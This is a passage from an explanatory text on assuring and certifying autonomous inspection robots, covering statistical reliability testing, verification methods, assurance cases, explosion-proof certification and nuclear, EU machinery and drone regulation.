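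The calculation also rests on assumptions that favour the robot. Twenty patrols on the same day share the same lighting, pallets and floor, so they are hardly independent. Salako and Zhao (2022) analysed a protection system for a nuclear power plant in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* and found that assuming independence can make reliability claims extremely optimistic. Their method accounts for doubt about independence in the estimate. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) adds that each test case must come up as often in testing as it will in real operation. Thirty thousand patrols of tidy aisles are therefore weak evidence about a store where forklifts leave pallets in the way every afternoon.

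More cautious statistical methods require more trials. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) starts from weak assumptions about the software and draws the most pessimistic conclusion they allow. Its examples based on a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 require about 46,900 to 51,900 failure-free demands. At 20 demands a day, that would take six to seven years.

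### Rates that testing can't reach

Some systems need failure rates far below these. A common target for catastrophic failures in airliners is one in a billion flight hours. Showing this by the 3/n rule would take three billion hours of testing, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still take about 340 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that no method avoids the long testing needed to show that such software is reliable enough. One idea is to write several versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in 1,000 hours and the failures are independent, three versions would all fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places, and showing that simultaneous failures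 are rare enough requires as much testing as the whole system would.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. Suppose an observer starts with no idea how reliable a program is, and treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n successes and no failures, the chance that the next m demands also succeed is:

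(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

After 1,000 successful patrols, the chance of another 1,000 without a failure is about 50%. Raising that chance to 99% would take about 99,000 successful patrols. Other evidence, such as a good development process or a record of similar products, can justify a more favourable starting point, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence could make up a difference of several powers of ten.

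Proof doesn't close this gap, because nobody has a good way to put a number such as 10⁻⁹ on the chance that the specification left something out. For the drum-store robot, a more practical approach is to keep the required rate modest, for example by having the robot drive slowly and keeping people out of the aisles while it works.

### When proof, simulation and trials disagree

When developers combine these methods, the results may conflict. In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) studied this with BERT 2, a humanoid robot that hands a person parts for assembling a table. BERT 2 should let go of a part only if its sensors indicate that the person is looking at it, touching it and pulling on it. The researchers required at least 95% of handovers to succeed in a factory and at least 60% in a research laboratory.

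In the first results, a PRISM model gave a success rate of almost exactly 100%, compared with 80 out of 100 in simulation and 88 out of 100 in trials with ten volunteers. A team relying on the model alone would have approved the robot for the factory.

The researchers went through the recordings to find out why. In the simulation, the robot often dropped the object before the handover, a failure the PRISM model had left out. The real robot's grip failed in only 3 of 100 separate tests, so the simulation overestimated how often this happened. But it didn't reproduce the sensor errors that caused most of the failures with volunteers. The team gave the simulated objects more realistic weights and materials, added tracking errors and let the simulated person pull more gently. The success rate in 500 new simulations was 87.8%.

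The PRISM model was harder to correct. Putting in the measured sensor errors left the result at almost 100%, because the modelled robot could keep taking new readings until it got the right ones. The measured errors, however, were rates per handover, so the team allowed each sensor only one reading:

| Change to the PRISM model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One reading per sensor, at the measured error rates | 90.0% |
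| Grip failures in 2% of handovers | 88.2% |
| Software crashes in 0.2% of handovers | 88.0% |

All three methods now agreed to within 0.2 percentage points, and Webster and colleagues conclude that this gives more confidence than the trials alone. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the final PRISM figure is 0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998, and the first three factors come from the same trials that it is supposed to confirm. With 88 successes in 100 trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 80% to 94%. A fairer test would be to predict the results of new trials, with different people or objects, before running them.

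The disagreements were more informative than the final agreement because they exposed the missing grip failures and the mistaken treatment of the sensors. The 500 simulations also produced one crash, when the software failed to connect to the motion planner in time and couldn't handle the error. In both simulation and trials, the robot sometimes broke its speed limit at the start, including in 20 of the 98 trials where the team could check. The PRISM model couldn't reveal this because it didn't include speeds.

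When results conflict, Webster and colleagues suggest checking the models of the system, the versions of the requirement that each method uses, and the tools. If the conflict remains, they suggest claiming only what all the results support. With estimates of 92%, 93% and 98%, that would be "92% or greater". This is more cautious than taking an average, but it is safe only if the lowest estimate isn't too high. Developers of the drum-store robot should be especially suspicious of a proof that gives a higher figure than the trials, because the trials include parts of the world that the model leaves out.

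### After a software update

All this evidence applies to one version of the robot. If the team completes 30,000 patrols and then updates the route planner so that the robot takes corners faster, the new version may fail in situations the old one never got into. Even a small change can cause such a failure, since a single wrong condition in a plan can keep the robot from ever backing away.

AJPF checks and simulations are easy to repeat when the software changes. Webster and colleagues' simulations took about 69 seconds each, so 500 of them would take less than ten hours on one computer. Physical trials take much longer, and a team that updates its software every month can never finish a four-year test of any one version.

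After an update repairs a failure, developers may want to start counting trials again from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more conservative to keep the failure and the earlier successes in the count, and to assume that the fix hasn't made the software any more reliable. Their criterion is the chance of handling a set number of future demands. With the simpler 95% bound, one failure in n trials gives an upper limit of about 4.7/n, so a claim of 1 in 10,000 needs about 47,400 trials in all. If the failure came on the 1,000th trial, the team would need another 46,400, compared with 30,000 for a fresh start. If it came on the 25,000th, the team would need another 22,400, fewer than for a fresh start. A careful team would use whichever number is larger.

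Updating the main controller does not invalidate the proofs about a separate safety system, but it makes the safety system's trial results less reliable. The new controller may make the robot approach obstacles faster or from different angles, so the safety system has to act in situations that were rare in the earlier trials.

Abeywickrama and colleagues have automated some of the work of keeping evidence up to date. When someone saves the file of properties, their software reruns PRISM and rebuilds the matching part of the assurance case, the structured argument that the robot is acceptable for its use. Saving a change to the model alone doesn't trigger this, so a developer who corrects the model's 1% chance of entering a forbidden zone has to remember to rerun the check.

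## What certifying an autonomous robot means

A software update raises a legal question as well as a technical one, because the old version's certificate may not cover the new version. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues describe certification as a legal rather than a scientific assessment, in which an independent body checks a system against regulations. Regulations are the rules, policies and laws that an acknowledged authority sets to ensure safe design and operation. A standard, usually written by a panel of experts, gives guidance on how to prove compliance.

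### Why a proof is not a certificate

An AJPF proof shows that one program satisfies one formula. A certifier still has to decide whether the formula expresses the regulation, whether AJPF is trustworthy, and whether the result matters for the owner's intended use.

Regulators write in ordinary language, which makes their rules hard to turn into logical formulas. Fisher and colleagues think existing software cannot yet turn existing standards into a clean formal specification. One tool they discuss, ARSENAL, turns written requirements into logic but has trouble with the different ways English expresses "not". A person therefore has to decide, for example, that "keep a safe distance" means 50 centimetres, and a certifier has to accept that decision.

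The stated use matters just as much. If the owner moves the drum-store robot from a locked store to one where people work, every proof about its program remains valid, but a certificate for the locked store would not cover the new use. A robot can also obtain a certificate without anyone having proved anything about its decisions.

### A robot certified for explosive atmospheres

ANYmal X is a four-legged robot that inspects oil, gas and chemical plants. According to *ANYmal X*, the product page of its maker, ANYbotics, the certification company Bureau Veritas examined the design and certified it for Zones 1 and 2. Explosive gas is likely to occur occasionally in Zone 1, and only rarely and briefly in Zone 2. The certificate doesn't extend to Zone 0, where such gas is present for long periods, or to explosive dust, hydrogen or acetylene.

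The robot's certificate covers explosion safety, not its ability to plan a path, walk its route and return to its charger without help. It is based on *Directive 2014/34/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), a European law for equipment that could cause an explosion "through their own potential sources of ignition". Annex II requires manufacturers to prevent explosive atmospheres from forming, if possible, and to prevent their ignition. The directive also covers control devices, but only where they affect the risk of explosion. For equipment such as this robot, "intended use" refers only to the equipment group and category that the manufacturer assigns. A robot could therefore meet all these requirements and still be unsafe around workers, for example by knocking one down the stairs.

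Engineer Live's *The first Ex-proof legged robot* reports that ANYmal X matched the performance, functionality, speed and mobility of the company's previous robot, which had no explosion protection. If so, the two robots behaved much the same, but only ANYmal X could enter Zone 1, because it was built to avoid igniting gas.

Staying within the limits of the certificate still depends on the robot's decisions. The robot must charge outside the hazardous area, and it finds its own way to the dock. A navigation error that took it into Zone 0 would put it outside its certified use.

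A certificate also applies to a particular design, and sometimes to a production line. Bureau Veritas (2023) announced that ANYmal X had been certified under IECEx, an international scheme for equipment used in explosive atmospheres. ANYbotics now lists IECEx certification as still to come, because it requires an audit of series production, which hasn't started. The robot may have been redesigned in between, which would explain the difference. Whatever the reason, buyers have to check that the certificate covers the robot on offer.

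### Reactions, rules and principles

A certificate that covered a robot's decisions would need several kinds of evidence. Fisher and colleagues sort these decisions into three layers. The reactions layer corresponds roughly to continuous control, and the other two divide the work of the decision-making program.

| Layer | What it handles | A decision in the drum store | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
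| Reactions | Constant small responses to the surroundings | Correct the steering when the robot drifts towards a row of drums | Mathematical analysis of the control, simulation, physical tests |
| Rules | Situations that written rules cover | Skip a waypoint where radiation exceeds the limit | Model checking of the decision-making program |
| Principles | Situations that the rules don't fit | Pass closer to a drum than the rules allow, to escape a spreading liquid | Model checking that the program follows agreed priorities |

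The evidence differs between layers because the expectations differ. *Summarising a Framework for the Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi et al., 2021), a short version of the framework paper, pairs the reactions layer with a continuous model of the expected surroundings and the rules layer with a list of anticipated scenarios. The principles layer has no such model because it deals with situations nobody anticipated.

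This leaves the principles layer with the least evidence. Fisher and colleagues knew of no proposals for testing it. Testing how it handles unanticipated situations is difficult because any scenario a tester thinks of has already been anticipated.

The robot must also recognise when the ordinary rules no longer fit. If no percept matches a film of liquid on the floor, the program continues the patrol and never applies the principles. A general percept such as "floor differs from map" would help, but it would also cause false alarms.

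Some robots can do without this layer. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a vacuum cleaner that switches off when it gets stuck or overheats, because the people in the house can walk round it. The drum-store robot could stop and call the operator. The software would no longer have to make the hardest decisions, but the certifier would need evidence that the operator can make them in time.

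### Requirements from human licences

Since written rules leave so much to common sense, Fisher and colleagues propose starting from the way people qualify for the same task. The developers consider what the licence assesses, what it takes for granted, which laws apply and when someone may justifiably break them, and what the equipment assumes about its user. Suppose a site authorises people to inspect drums after some training and a test. The process might then give these requirements:

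| Source of the requirement | A human inspector | The robot |
|---|---|---|
| Physical skill, assessed | Walks the aisles without touching a drum | Steers within its clearance in simulation and in tests of its sensors and motors |
| Knowledge, assessed | Knows what a bulging drum looks like | Reports bulging drums in varied scenarios |
| Rules, assessed | Knows which areas are closed | Never selects a waypoint in a closed area, by model checking |
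| Justified exceptions | Abandons the round to raise the alarm for an injured colleague | Ranks the colleague above the round, by model checking if the ranking is explicit and by scenarios if not |
| Ordinary abilities, not assessed | Notices smoke, an alarm or a dead dosimeter | Detects each of these, provided someone has listed it |
| Equipment made for people | Opens the door by its handle | Has an arm for the handle, a radio link to a motor on the door, or a new door |

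The developers have to adapt the human test. A written exam works for people because they have limited memories and must reason about the subject to answer. Software could store every answer without being able to apply any of them, so Fisher and colleagues recommend scenarios that require it to use the knowledge. Other parts of the human assessment become unnecessary. A robot doesn't need to be assessed on how it takes criticism, because it has no ego, and one that patrols only one store doesn't need to know the rules for the rest of the site.

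A driving test lasts less than an hour and samples a few manoeuvres. By the 3/n rule, an hour without a dangerous error shows, with 95% confidence, only that the driver makes fewer than about three such errors an hour. That evidence alone would not justify a licence, but the examiner can rely on it because the candidate is a person who has spent years judging distances, recognising children and dogs, and avoiding injury. Someone who stops for a cyclist in the rain will almost certainly stop for one in sunshine.

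That presumption does not hold for a robot. Software that detects every bare drum may miss one wrapped in clear plastic, a mistake that no human inspector would make and no examiner would think to test for. A robot may also lack the abilities that matter most in an emergency. Fisher and colleagues mention Qantas flight 32, on which an engine exploded and set off many seemingly unrelated alerts. The pilot worked out what had happened and landed safely.

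Their process includes a step for unassessed abilities, but it gives no way of telling when the list is complete, and they acknowledge that it is an outline that needs more work. It is useful for finding requirements but a poor basis for claiming that none are missing. Developers can shorten the list by narrowing the robot's job. For example, a robot that patrols a locked store at night doesn't need to tell colleagues from visitors.

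One advantage of the robot is that a model checker can run its decision-making program through every sequence of percepts in the model, whereas an examiner can only sample what a person knows about the rules.

### Must the hazards stay the same?

Fisher and colleagues argue that current certification often assumes that the set of hazards is finite, that developers can identify them all beforehand, and that the set won't change during the system's lifetime. When these assumptions hold, developers can list the hazards, assess each one and reduce its risk. They expect that insisting on these assumptions would stifle the use of autonomy in all but the most static environments.

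Finiteness is the least troublesome, because one broad description can cover an unlimited number of causes. For example, "the robot touches a drum" covers contact caused by a slipping wheel, a misplaced pallet or a fault nobody has imagined. A safety system that limits speed and distance can protect against many of these causes without identifying them.

Identifying the hazards beforehand is harder, even in a drum store. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop with six British regulatory and assurance bodies, which discussed a Scout Mini inspecting a room that contains radioactive material. The mission assumed that radiation levels would stay stable once the robot was inside. A leak in a drum store would break that assumption, and the robot would be there to find damaged drums.

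Certification can allow for some changes to a product. The explosive-atmospheres directive requires manufacturers to take account of changes in a product's design, and an importer or distributor who modifies a product in a way that may affect compliance takes on the manufacturer's duties. A scheme like this assumes that the product stays the same between releases, which suits a robot whose developers issue an update every few months. The developers can list the hazards again and repeat the checks for each update, although repeating physical trials may take years.

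A robot that learns while it works has no such release date. It might find that cutting a corner saves battery charge, and adopt the habit between two patrols. Fisher and colleagues see two ways to assess new behaviour. The robot can stop work while someone checks the behaviour, or carry on if a fast enough check exists. The developers could also build a model from records of the robot's patrols and verify the model, but the result would cover only behaviour the robot had already shown.

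For a nuclear store, the simplest answer is to switch off learning before the robot goes in. The learned software may still be hard to analyse, but at least the robot on patrol is the one the certifier examined. If the robot has to keep learning, a fixed safety system can limit how it acts on what it learns.

Tools can help keep an assurance case up to date. *ACCESS* (2024) describes methods that connect the case to a model of the system, so that a model checker can recheck the claims when the model changes. But a recheck covers only claims already in the case. If an update lets the robot open doors, somebody still has to realise that it could now let contaminated air out.

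### A small assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument for accepting a system. Engineers often draw it as a diagram in one of two notations. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) has goals at the top, strategies that break them into smaller goals, and evidence, called "solutions", at the bottom. Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE) uses the three elements in its name. Both let a reader trace each claim to its support.

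For the drum store, the top claim could be that the robot's body stays at least 50 centimetres from every drum during a patrol. The context is one store, one software version and a top speed of 0.1 metres per second. With the braking figures used earlier, the robot needs 2.5 centimetres to stop at that speed. If its distance estimates can be wrong by 8 centimetres, the "too close" warning has to trigger at 50 + 8 + 2.5 = 60.5 centimetres. Five smaller claims support the top one:

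| Claim | Evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A. Distance estimates are wrong by at most 8 cm | Recorded patrols of the same store | Covers 95% of patrols |
| B. The agent receives "too close" whenever the estimate is below 60.5 cm | Proof or tests of the code that produces the percept | The code may ignore the size of the robot's body |
| C. An agent that believes "too close" orders a stop and does not drive on | AJPF | No deadline for the stop |
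| D. The robot travels at most 2.5 cm after crossing the threshold | Timed braking tests of the whole robot on the store's floor | The floor may be wet or the tyres worn |
| E. Nobody moves a drum during a patrol | Locked door and a site rule | Someone may break the rule |

When the estimate reaches 60.5 centimetres, the real distance is at least 52.5 centimetres by claim A. Claims B and C ensure that the agent orders a stop, and by claim D the robot halts with at least 50 centimetres left. Claim E rules out a drum coming towards the robot. Claim C sets no deadline, but the braking tests in D make up for this because they time the whole sequence.

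Claim A is the weakest of the five. If each of the other four fails in one patrol out of 1,000, the chance that at least one of the five fails is at most 5% + 4 × 0.1% = 5.4%, or about one patrol a day if the robot makes 20. The robot wouldn't come too close on every such patrol, but the argument would no longer rule it out. Making B, C, D and E perfect would lower the figure only to 5%, while halving the failures of A would lower it to 2.9%. The developers should therefore spend their next month on the sensors, even though the AJPF proof is the most impressive item in the table.

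The regulatory bodies at the workshop also expected an assurance case to state its assumptions, cover fallback modes as well as normal operation, and contain evidence that the AI and the safety system are independent and that operators can intervene. The group discussing the nuclear robot advised limiting safety claims to the autonomous parts and using proven technology for the rest. It also warned that errors in the robot's estimate of its position could lead to missed inspections. For example, a robot that always keeps its distance is still a hazard if it inspects a sound drum twice and misses the corroded one beside it.

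### Does certification make robots safer?

The best argument for certification is that it lets useful robots into places that would otherwise be closed to them. According to JPT, an oil industry magazine, equipment for inspections in or near explosive atmospheres must have a certificate. The magazine quotes a robotics manager at Petronas, the Malaysian oil company, as saying that ANYmal X's certificate would let the company bring it "very close to our process area". Each inspection by the robot can spare a worker a visit. The directive also makes access to the market predictable. A product that meets the published European standards counts as meeting the requirements those standards cover, and no member state may then block its sale on those grounds.

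ANYbotics claimed in *World's Only Scalable Ex-proof Robot Inspection Solution Now Available to Industry* (2022) that it had more than 500 reservations when it opened commercial orders. This suggests demand for the robot, but the figure comes from the vendor and counts reservations rather than working robots. Series production of the current version has not yet begun.

Railways provide a longer record. Fisher and colleagues describe them as strictly regulated, and report that driverless underground trains in Nuremberg had run for over a decade with more than 99% punctuality and no accidents. Strict approval and automation can therefore coexist, but it is unclear how much the approval contributed to these results, since obstacles are rare on underground tracks.

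The lack of an accepted route to approval may delay the deployment of robots. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) write that the difficulty of demonstrating safety limits the use of AI in the nuclear industry. They list acceptable assurance for autonomy in nuclear settings as an open problem.

The opposing argument is that certification rewards developers for producing the right documents. If meeting a standard counts as meeting the law, a company has little commercial reason to look for dangers the standard omits. Fisher and colleagues describe railway assessments as "strongly schematic", but this is at most indirect support, because a fixed procedure can still be a good one. A certificate can also seem to cover more than it does. Bureau Veritas presented ANYmal X as the first "fully autonomous Ex-certified legged inspection robot", and a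 hurried buyer could easily conclude that the certificate covered the robot's autonomy.

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious fire hazards. The people compiling it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had been in service for decades, and had treated the work largely as a paperwork exercise.

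The Nimrod case is a reason not to certify a system based on an argument that nobody has seriously tried to refute. The explosion tests on a robot's casing don't have this weakness, because a bad design can fail them. An assurance case for the drum-store robot also needs checks that a bad design can fail. For example, the certifier could have someone outside the project leave plastic-wrapped pallets in the aisles and see whether claim A still holds.

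## What regulators require in nuclear sites, factories and airspace

The owner of a British nuclear site would have to argue in a safety case that the drum-store robot is safe enough to use there. A manufacturer selling a similar robot to a factory in the European Union (EU) would declare that the robot meets a list of legal requirements. A company that wants to fly a drone out of its pilot's sight would usually need permission from an aviation authority. Each regime makes a different party responsible for proving safety and sets different requirements for the person supervising the machine.

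### Nuclear sites in the UK

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) regulates safety at British nuclear sites. *Regulatory sandboxing* (ONR, 2026) describes the law that ONR enforces as largely goal-setting, meaning that it states what a site must achieve but not how. The company that holds the site licence, called the licensee, must show in its safety case that its risks are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In British law, this means the licensee must take every precaution unless the money, time and trouble involved would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

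Licensees usually make this argument by following established good practice. They turn to a cost-benefit analysis only where no good practice fits, Anderson and Dennis explain. This puts autonomous robots at a disadvantage, because little good practice exists for them yet.

The safety case begins with the hazards of a particular robot doing a particular task in a particular place, so a general analysis from the robot's manufacturer isn't enough. The licensee then compares the options, which for the drum store might be a human inspector, fixed cameras and detectors, a remote-controlled robot and an autonomous one. If fixed cameras could see every drum, the licensee would find it hard to justify a mobile robot, especially an autonomous one. The comparison can count long-term benefits, so a licensee may argue for a prototype that isn't yet the best choice for the task.

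Once the licensee has chosen a robot, it must provide two kinds of evidence for the robot's safety functions. The first shows that the developers followed a well-controlled process. The second comes from independent checks of the finished software and its tests. These checks can include statistical testing and automated code analysis.

The amount of evidence the licensee needs depends on the harm a failure could cause. For their imaginary robot boat, Anderson and Dennis assumed that a collision in the fuel pond would expose a worker to less than 2 millisieverts of radiation. They consider the same safeguards suitable up to 20 millisieverts, the annual legal limit for a British radiation worker. They also argue that autonomy alone doesn't always require new safeguards, since nuclear sites keep a robot's surroundings well controlled and existing barriers may be enough.

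A licensee can buy a robot from a contractor, but the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) says legal accountability stays with the licensee. The licensee must therefore understand how the robot can fail, even if the supplier treats the training data as a trade secret.

### Guidance for nuclear robots

*Regulating Safety and Security in Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck and Farrell, 2020) reports on two workshops where the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) met nuclear operators, robot developers and academics. At the time, ONR had no guidance specific to autonomous systems. Its general guides were more descriptive than prescriptive, which made them hard to turn into a formal specification.

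The second workshop discussed what would change if software controlled four robotic systems, two for laser cutting and two for remote handling or maintenance. Participants pointed out that a robot creates hazards outside its workplace, because people have to transport, clean and maintain it. If it breaks down, people can also end up going back into the place it was meant to keep them out of. Participants also worried that workers would become complacent. They found no standard good practice for building robots that can be robustly verified, so the organisers began to write some with ONR.

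*Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021) is a white paper from RAIN, a British research programme on robotics and AI for nuclear sites. Its online record lists the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) among the author affiliations. The white paper recommends making high-risk decisions in components that developers can verify, for example with formal methods. It also recommends that a machine-learning component's output pass through a "governor" that is easier to analyse before it reaches the motors.

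Much of the other advice is to introduce autonomy gradually. Developers can start with remote control and hand over a few decisions at a time. Before software takes over a task important to safety, it can only advise the operator for a period, so that people can compare its decisions with their own. Existing physical barriers should stay in place at first, and remote control should remain available as a backup. Robots should not learn while in service unless absolutely necessary.

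One recommendation would allow people near the robot only after developers have demonstrated that it cannot harm them under any circumstances, including failures. Taken literally, this is too strict, because nobody could demonstrate it for a robot heavy enough to injure someone's foot. The ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle is less demanding, since it can accept some remaining risk.

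The backup recommendation conflicts with a more recent design, a three-mode inspection robot that Abeywickrama and colleagues modelled in 2025. Its safety wrapper ignores the operator's commands in Caution and Emergency Retrieval modes to prevent unsafe overrides. But it also means the operator can't drive the robot out after a critical radiation reading.

The three-mode design also has to meet the expectation at the 2024 workshop that operators can intervene. Abeywickrama and colleagues report that the regulators wanted developers to plan for foreseeable misuse by operators too. A licensee would have to explain how the design meets both expectations. One way would be to let the operator command only a slow retreat along the route the robot has just travelled.

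### What the Canadian, British and American regulators agree on

CNSC, ONR and NRC's *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) sets out principles shared by the nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the United States. The paper is neither a requirement nor guidance, and approval in one country doesn't bind the other two. It sorts uses of AI into four regions by how serious a failure would be and how much the system does without people. The table's examples apply these regions to the drum store.

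| | A person can check the output before it has any effect | The system acts with little or no human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Failure has little or no effect on safety | Region 1: software suggests the order in which staff review photographs | Region 2: the robot picks its own route, at a speed too low to damage a drum |
| Failure could seriously affect safety | Region 3: software judges whether a drum is sound, and an inspector checks its verdict | Region 4: the robot decides to lift a corroded drum |

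In region 4, people may not have time to check the AI's output, so either the AI has to work properly or a more robust system has to limit the damage when it doesn't. One robot can have functions in several regions, and a licensee could seek approval for its patrol function long before seeking approval for its lifting function.

Even a use that looks harmless can affect safety indirectly. The regulators describe software that recommends less maintenance on a power station's turbine. If the turbine shuts down more often as a result, the reactor also has to shut down more often, which puts extra demands on its protection system. Similarly, a drum-store robot that keeps getting stuck could affect safety because more people would have to go into the store.

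The regulators write that no method exists to quantify the probability that an AI component fails. Developers therefore can't assign such a component to a failure band in IEC 61508. The regulators recommend using the simplest suitable technology and relying on independent, conventional systems to contain the AI's failures. They accept that the benefits can outweigh the risk. For example, if an AI system replaces a worker's hands inside a glove box, a sealed container for handling radioactive material, the risk of damage to the container may be negligible compared with the reduction in the worker's radiation dose.

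The paper defines AI as technologies that learn from data or experience, so a Gwendolen agent isn't AI by this definition. It may not count as autonomous either, because the paper uses that word only for systems that can respond to situations nobody programmed or anticipated, and calls a system that follows predefined rules automation. These definitions should help the developers of a verified agent, because the regulators' warning about unknown failure probabilities concerns learned components, and a licensee could assess the agent under existing standards for nuclear software. But if a neural network supplies the agent's percepts, the warning applies to the network.

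The paper lists operator issues that developers have to settle before the system goes into service: who notices that a person needs to intervene, how control passes to that person, and when control can return to the machine. The display has to support the transfer in normal conditions and after a failure.

### Trials and approvals since 2022

Robots now work in some of the most radioactive parts of Sellafield. ONR's *Innovative use of robots and unmanned aerial vehicles at Sellafield* (2023) reported that the regulator and the site had overcome "perceived blockers" to robots and drones. The word "perceived" suggests some obstacles were misunderstandings about the rules.

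According to Sellafield Ltd's *How are robot dogs helping clean up Sellafield?*, the company demonstrated Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, on the site in 2022/23. The following year it sent a customised Spot into a highly radioactive area for the first time, where the robot completed routine inspection routes and collected images and radiation data. AtkinsRéalis (2025), an engineering company that works with the site, announced in March 2025 that staff had operated a robot there from outside the licensed site. *New robot swabbing technology trialled for the first time at Sellafield* (2026) describes a further trial in which a robot swabbed surfaces to check for contamination, a task workers otherwise do by hand.

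These trials show that a licensee can get robots accepted in radioactive areas, but they are weak evidence about autonomous decisions. The March 2025 trial, for example, tested only remote operation over a secure network.

ONR has examined AI separately in "regulatory sandboxes", where regulators and companies work through a proposed use before anyone applies to deploy it. ONR's *Outcomes of nuclear AI regulatory sandbox pilot published* (2023) reports that the first pilot recommended introducing AI in phases to build confidence and experience. A second project, which ran from September 2025 to March 2026, looked at image analysis for finding defects in X-ray images of welds and for helping to separate intermediate-level waste from low-level waste. Both applications use a model that stops learning before it goes into service.

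Participants wrote part of a mock assurance case for each use, with three main claims: the requirements are sufficiently defined, the system meets them at the start, and the system will go on meeting them. The last claim covers software updates and gradual changes in the data. Developers need a method for deciding what each change affects, but ONR doesn't expect them to revalidate everything after every change. For the drum-store robot, a new radio might need only a few tests, whereas a new camera could invalidate all the evidence about how well the robot recognises damaged drums.

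The project found no fundamental reason why the two proposals would be incompatible with existing regulation. ONR (2026) said afterwards that a wider range of AI uses can be pursued safely within the present framework. However, the project report is not a formal regulatory position, and neither proposal involved a robot choosing where to go. The report also describes only limited examples of AI in operation at nuclear installations, particularly for safety-related functions.

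Research that ONR commissioned from the consultancy Adelard is more cautious. According to ONR's summary, researchers have not yet found suitable ways to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences, but many uses are still possible if AI works alongside other technology. The easiest design to justify for the drum store is therefore probably a robot that uses AI to find its way and recognise damaged drums, with a conventional guard to stop it. ONR also says temporary precautions may be appropriate while people are still learning about the risks, so the licensee could, for example, set a lower speed limit for the robot's first months.

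### Factories in the EU

In a factory, most of the burden of proof falls on the manufacturer. The EU's Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Under the regulation, the manufacturer must assess the machine's risks, design it to meet health and safety requirements, compile technical documents, and sign a declaration that the machine complies. For most machines, no outside body has to examine the design before sale, although national authorities can demand the documents later.

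Annex I lists the exceptions. The six categories of product in Part A always need assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved. Two of these categories involve machine learning: one covers safety components with fully or partially "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, and the other covers machines with such a system built in. Manufacturers may assess Part B products alone only if they follow standards or specifications that cover all the relevant requirements.

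The machine-learning categories depend on whether the learned software performs a safety function. Suppose a factory robot steers with a neural network, and a conventional laser scanner stops it when somebody comes close. The network doesn't perform the safety function, so it doesn't trigger an outside assessment. If the manufacturer removes the scanner and relies on a learning system to detect people, a notified body has to examine that system. Manufacturers therefore have a commercial reason to keep machine learning out of safety functions, much as nuclear licensees have a regulatory one. The wording of the categories doesn't make clear whether they cover a network that finished learning before sale.

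The regulation has rules for autonomous mobile machinery, which it defines as mobile machinery with a mode in which the essential safety functions work without an operator's constant involvement. Such a machine must either stay in an enclosed zone surrounded by protective equipment or detect people and obstacles itself. Its control system must keep it within its defined task and area of movement. Where software performs a safety function, the machine must also record data about safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must make it possible to keep those records for a year. A rational agent would make such records useful, because it can log the beliefs behind each choice.

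Where relevant, the machine also needs a supervisory function that gives a remote supervisor information and warnings about dangerous situations. The supervisor's commands are limited to starting the machine, stopping it, or moving it to a safe position and state. These commands must work only when the supervisor can see the area, directly or through cameras, and the protective devices are operating. If the supervisory function isn't active, the machine must not run.

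This is a much narrower role than the remote-control backup in the British white paper. The factory supervisor can't use this function to steer the robot through an awkward gap or order it to move with its protective scanner switched off. The restriction prevents some dangerous mistakes, but it also means that someone may have to walk over and free a stranded robot. That is much less of a problem in most factories than in a radioactive waste store.

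The EU's AI Act can also affect machines whose safety functions use AI. The EU amended the act in 2026, so the duties and dates in the original text may no longer apply.

Manufacturers usually turn to technical standards for the details. ISO 10218:2025 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Its first part covers the robot, and its second covers the complete application, including the tool the robot holds and the space around it. A robot arm that is harmless with an empty gripper may be dangerous when it holds a knife. The 2025 edition also includes material on people and robots sharing a workspace, which ISO previously published separately. Driverless trucks that move pallets around a factory have their own standard, ISO 3691-4, which fits wheeled robots more closely than ISO 10218 does.

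Following a standard is voluntary, but complying with one whose reference the EU has published brings a legal presumption of compliance, as it does for equipment for explosive atmospheres. IEEE 7009-2024, on the fail-safe design of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, comes from an American engineering body outside the EU system. It can help a developer choose a safe state and plan how the robot will reach it, but complying with it doesn't bring that presumption.

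### Drones beyond the pilot's sight

Aviation rules use different terms. In the EU's drone rules, Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947, the "operator" is the company or person responsible for the flights, and the "remote pilot" is the person at the controls. An "autonomous operation" is one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene. This excludes a drone that flies a whole route by itself if the remote pilot can still intervene. A drum-store robot with a working remote stop button wouldn't meet the definition either.

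Drone flights beyond the pilot's sight generally fall into the "specific" category, between low-risk flights that need no authorisation and flights that need a certified aircraft. The company flying the drone must normally get authorisation from the national aviation authority, based on a risk assessment. The usual method, SORA (Specific Operations Risk Assessment), estimates the danger to people on the ground and the chance of meeting another aircraft. It combines the two estimates into one of six levels, which determines how thoroughly the company must meet a list of safety objectives.

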